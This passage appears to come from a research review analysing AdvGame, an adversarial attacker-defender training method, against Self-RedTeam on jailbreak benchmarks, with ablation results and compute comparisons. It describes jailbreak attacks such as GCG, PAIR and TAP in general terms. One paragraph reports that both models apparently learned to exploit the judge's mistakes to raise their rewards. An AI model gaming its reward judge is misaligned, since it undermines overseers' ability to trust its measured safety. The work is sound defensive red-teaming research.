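On Qwen, AdvGame has a large advantage over Self-RedTeam on both the fixed prompts and the readable prompts that PAIR and TAP adapt to each model. GPT-4o judged the fixed-prompt tests, and neither method had used it as a training judge. The advantage disappears on GCG, a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients and can produce unreadable text. Against GCG, Self-RedTeam did slightly better than AdvGame on Qwen and slightly worse on Llama. AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so even a perfect defence against it would not guarantee resistance to GCG.

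The Llama defender trained with AdvGame did worse on DAN than the one trained with Self-RedTeam, and it answered only 69.9 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write many harmless prompts that looked like attacks, so the defender had little practice with them. This is the problem with prompts the attacker never sends, arising in practice. The same defender became more willing to answer XSTest's prompts, which contain alarming words but are not structured like attacks.

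AdvGame largely preserved general usefulness. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests, Qwen's score rose from 55.5 to 61.3, compared with 52.2 for Self-RedTeam. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell slightly, from 29.9 to 27.6. Training also produced a capable attacker. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 55.6 per cent of requests against the original Qwen model, but on only 11.3 per cent against its own defender.

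The Llama comparison is less reliable than the Qwen one because Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy of Self-RedTeam for Llama, while for Qwen they used a model that Self-RedTeam's developers had released. Their Llama copy let through 11.5 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 21.4 per cent for the version the developers reported, but it also answered fewer harmless prompts, 72.8 per cent compared with 93.6 per cent. Differences in training or testing could explain these gaps.

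AdvGame was also allowed much more computation. Paulus and colleagues gave each run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 768 processor-hours. *Chasing Moving Targets* reports that Self-RedTeam's runs typically took two to four hours on four H200s. AdvGame may therefore have used 50 to 100 times as much computation, or less if some runs stopped early. Its Qwen runs also used a 32-billion-parameter judge, while Self-RedTeam used a 7-billion-parameter classifier.

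### What caused the improvement?

Paulus and colleagues repeated the Qwen training with parts of the method changed. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with Self-RedTeam for comparison:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame, full DPO method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores replies separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
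| No averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |

In the second row, the attacker learned to produce correctly formatted prompts but got no reward for successful attacks. The defender did almost as well on HarmBench as in the full method. It failed about twice as often on WildJailbreak, but still achieved about 87 per cent of the full method's reduction in failures there. Most of the improvement on these tests therefore did not require the attacker to get better at attacking, let alone reach an equilibrium with the defender. These results do not include harmless prompts, where Wen and colleagues found the main benefit of a learning attacker.

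The judge made a larger difference. When it scored each reply separately instead of comparing two, training rewards were higher but attacks succeeded more often. Paulus and colleagues suspect that both models had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They saw a similar rise in rewards with a smaller judge. Both results suggest that the theorem's assumption of a correct judge matters in practice.

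Removing weight averaging hurt performance the most. Without it, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it still used separate models and swapped rewards. In the full method, versions of both models with running averages of their weights generate the prompts and replies used in training. Paulus and colleagues suggest that this stops the models from overfitting to recent changes.

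The amount of averaging they used is unclear. They call 0.95 a decay rate, which normally means that the old average keeps 95 per cent of the weight at each step, but their formula gives 95 per cent to the newest model. The usual meaning seems more likely, because an average that followed the newest model so closely probably wouldn't have such a large effect.

In the two-target game, responding to a delayed average of the opponent's strategy makes the outward spiral grow faster, so the benefit of averaging need not come from stopping the two sides from cycling. But the average itself stays closer to the equilibrium, and AdvGame uses the averaged weights as its finished models. The benefit could therefore come from better training data, a better choice of final model, or both.

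The effect of averaging weights also depends on the learning algorithm. With GRPO, which MAGIC uses to compare groups of attempts, generating the training data from averaged weights raised attack success from 14.9 to 33.6 per cent on HarmBench and from 22.3 to 55.6 per cent on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues credit DPO's better results partly to learning from preferences. But their main GRPO version uses a judge that scores each reply separately. With that kind of judge, DPO and GRPO were nearly equal on HarmBench, GRPO did better on WildJailbreak, and DPO did better on DAN.

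The GRPO version of AdvGame is the one most similar to Self-RedTeam. It differs mainly in using separate models and swapped rewards, although the judge and computing budget also differ. It did only slightly better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench, but much better on WildJailbreak, PAIR and TAP. It did worse on GCG, with an attack success rate of 32.9 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues did not test the separate models and the swapped rewards individually.
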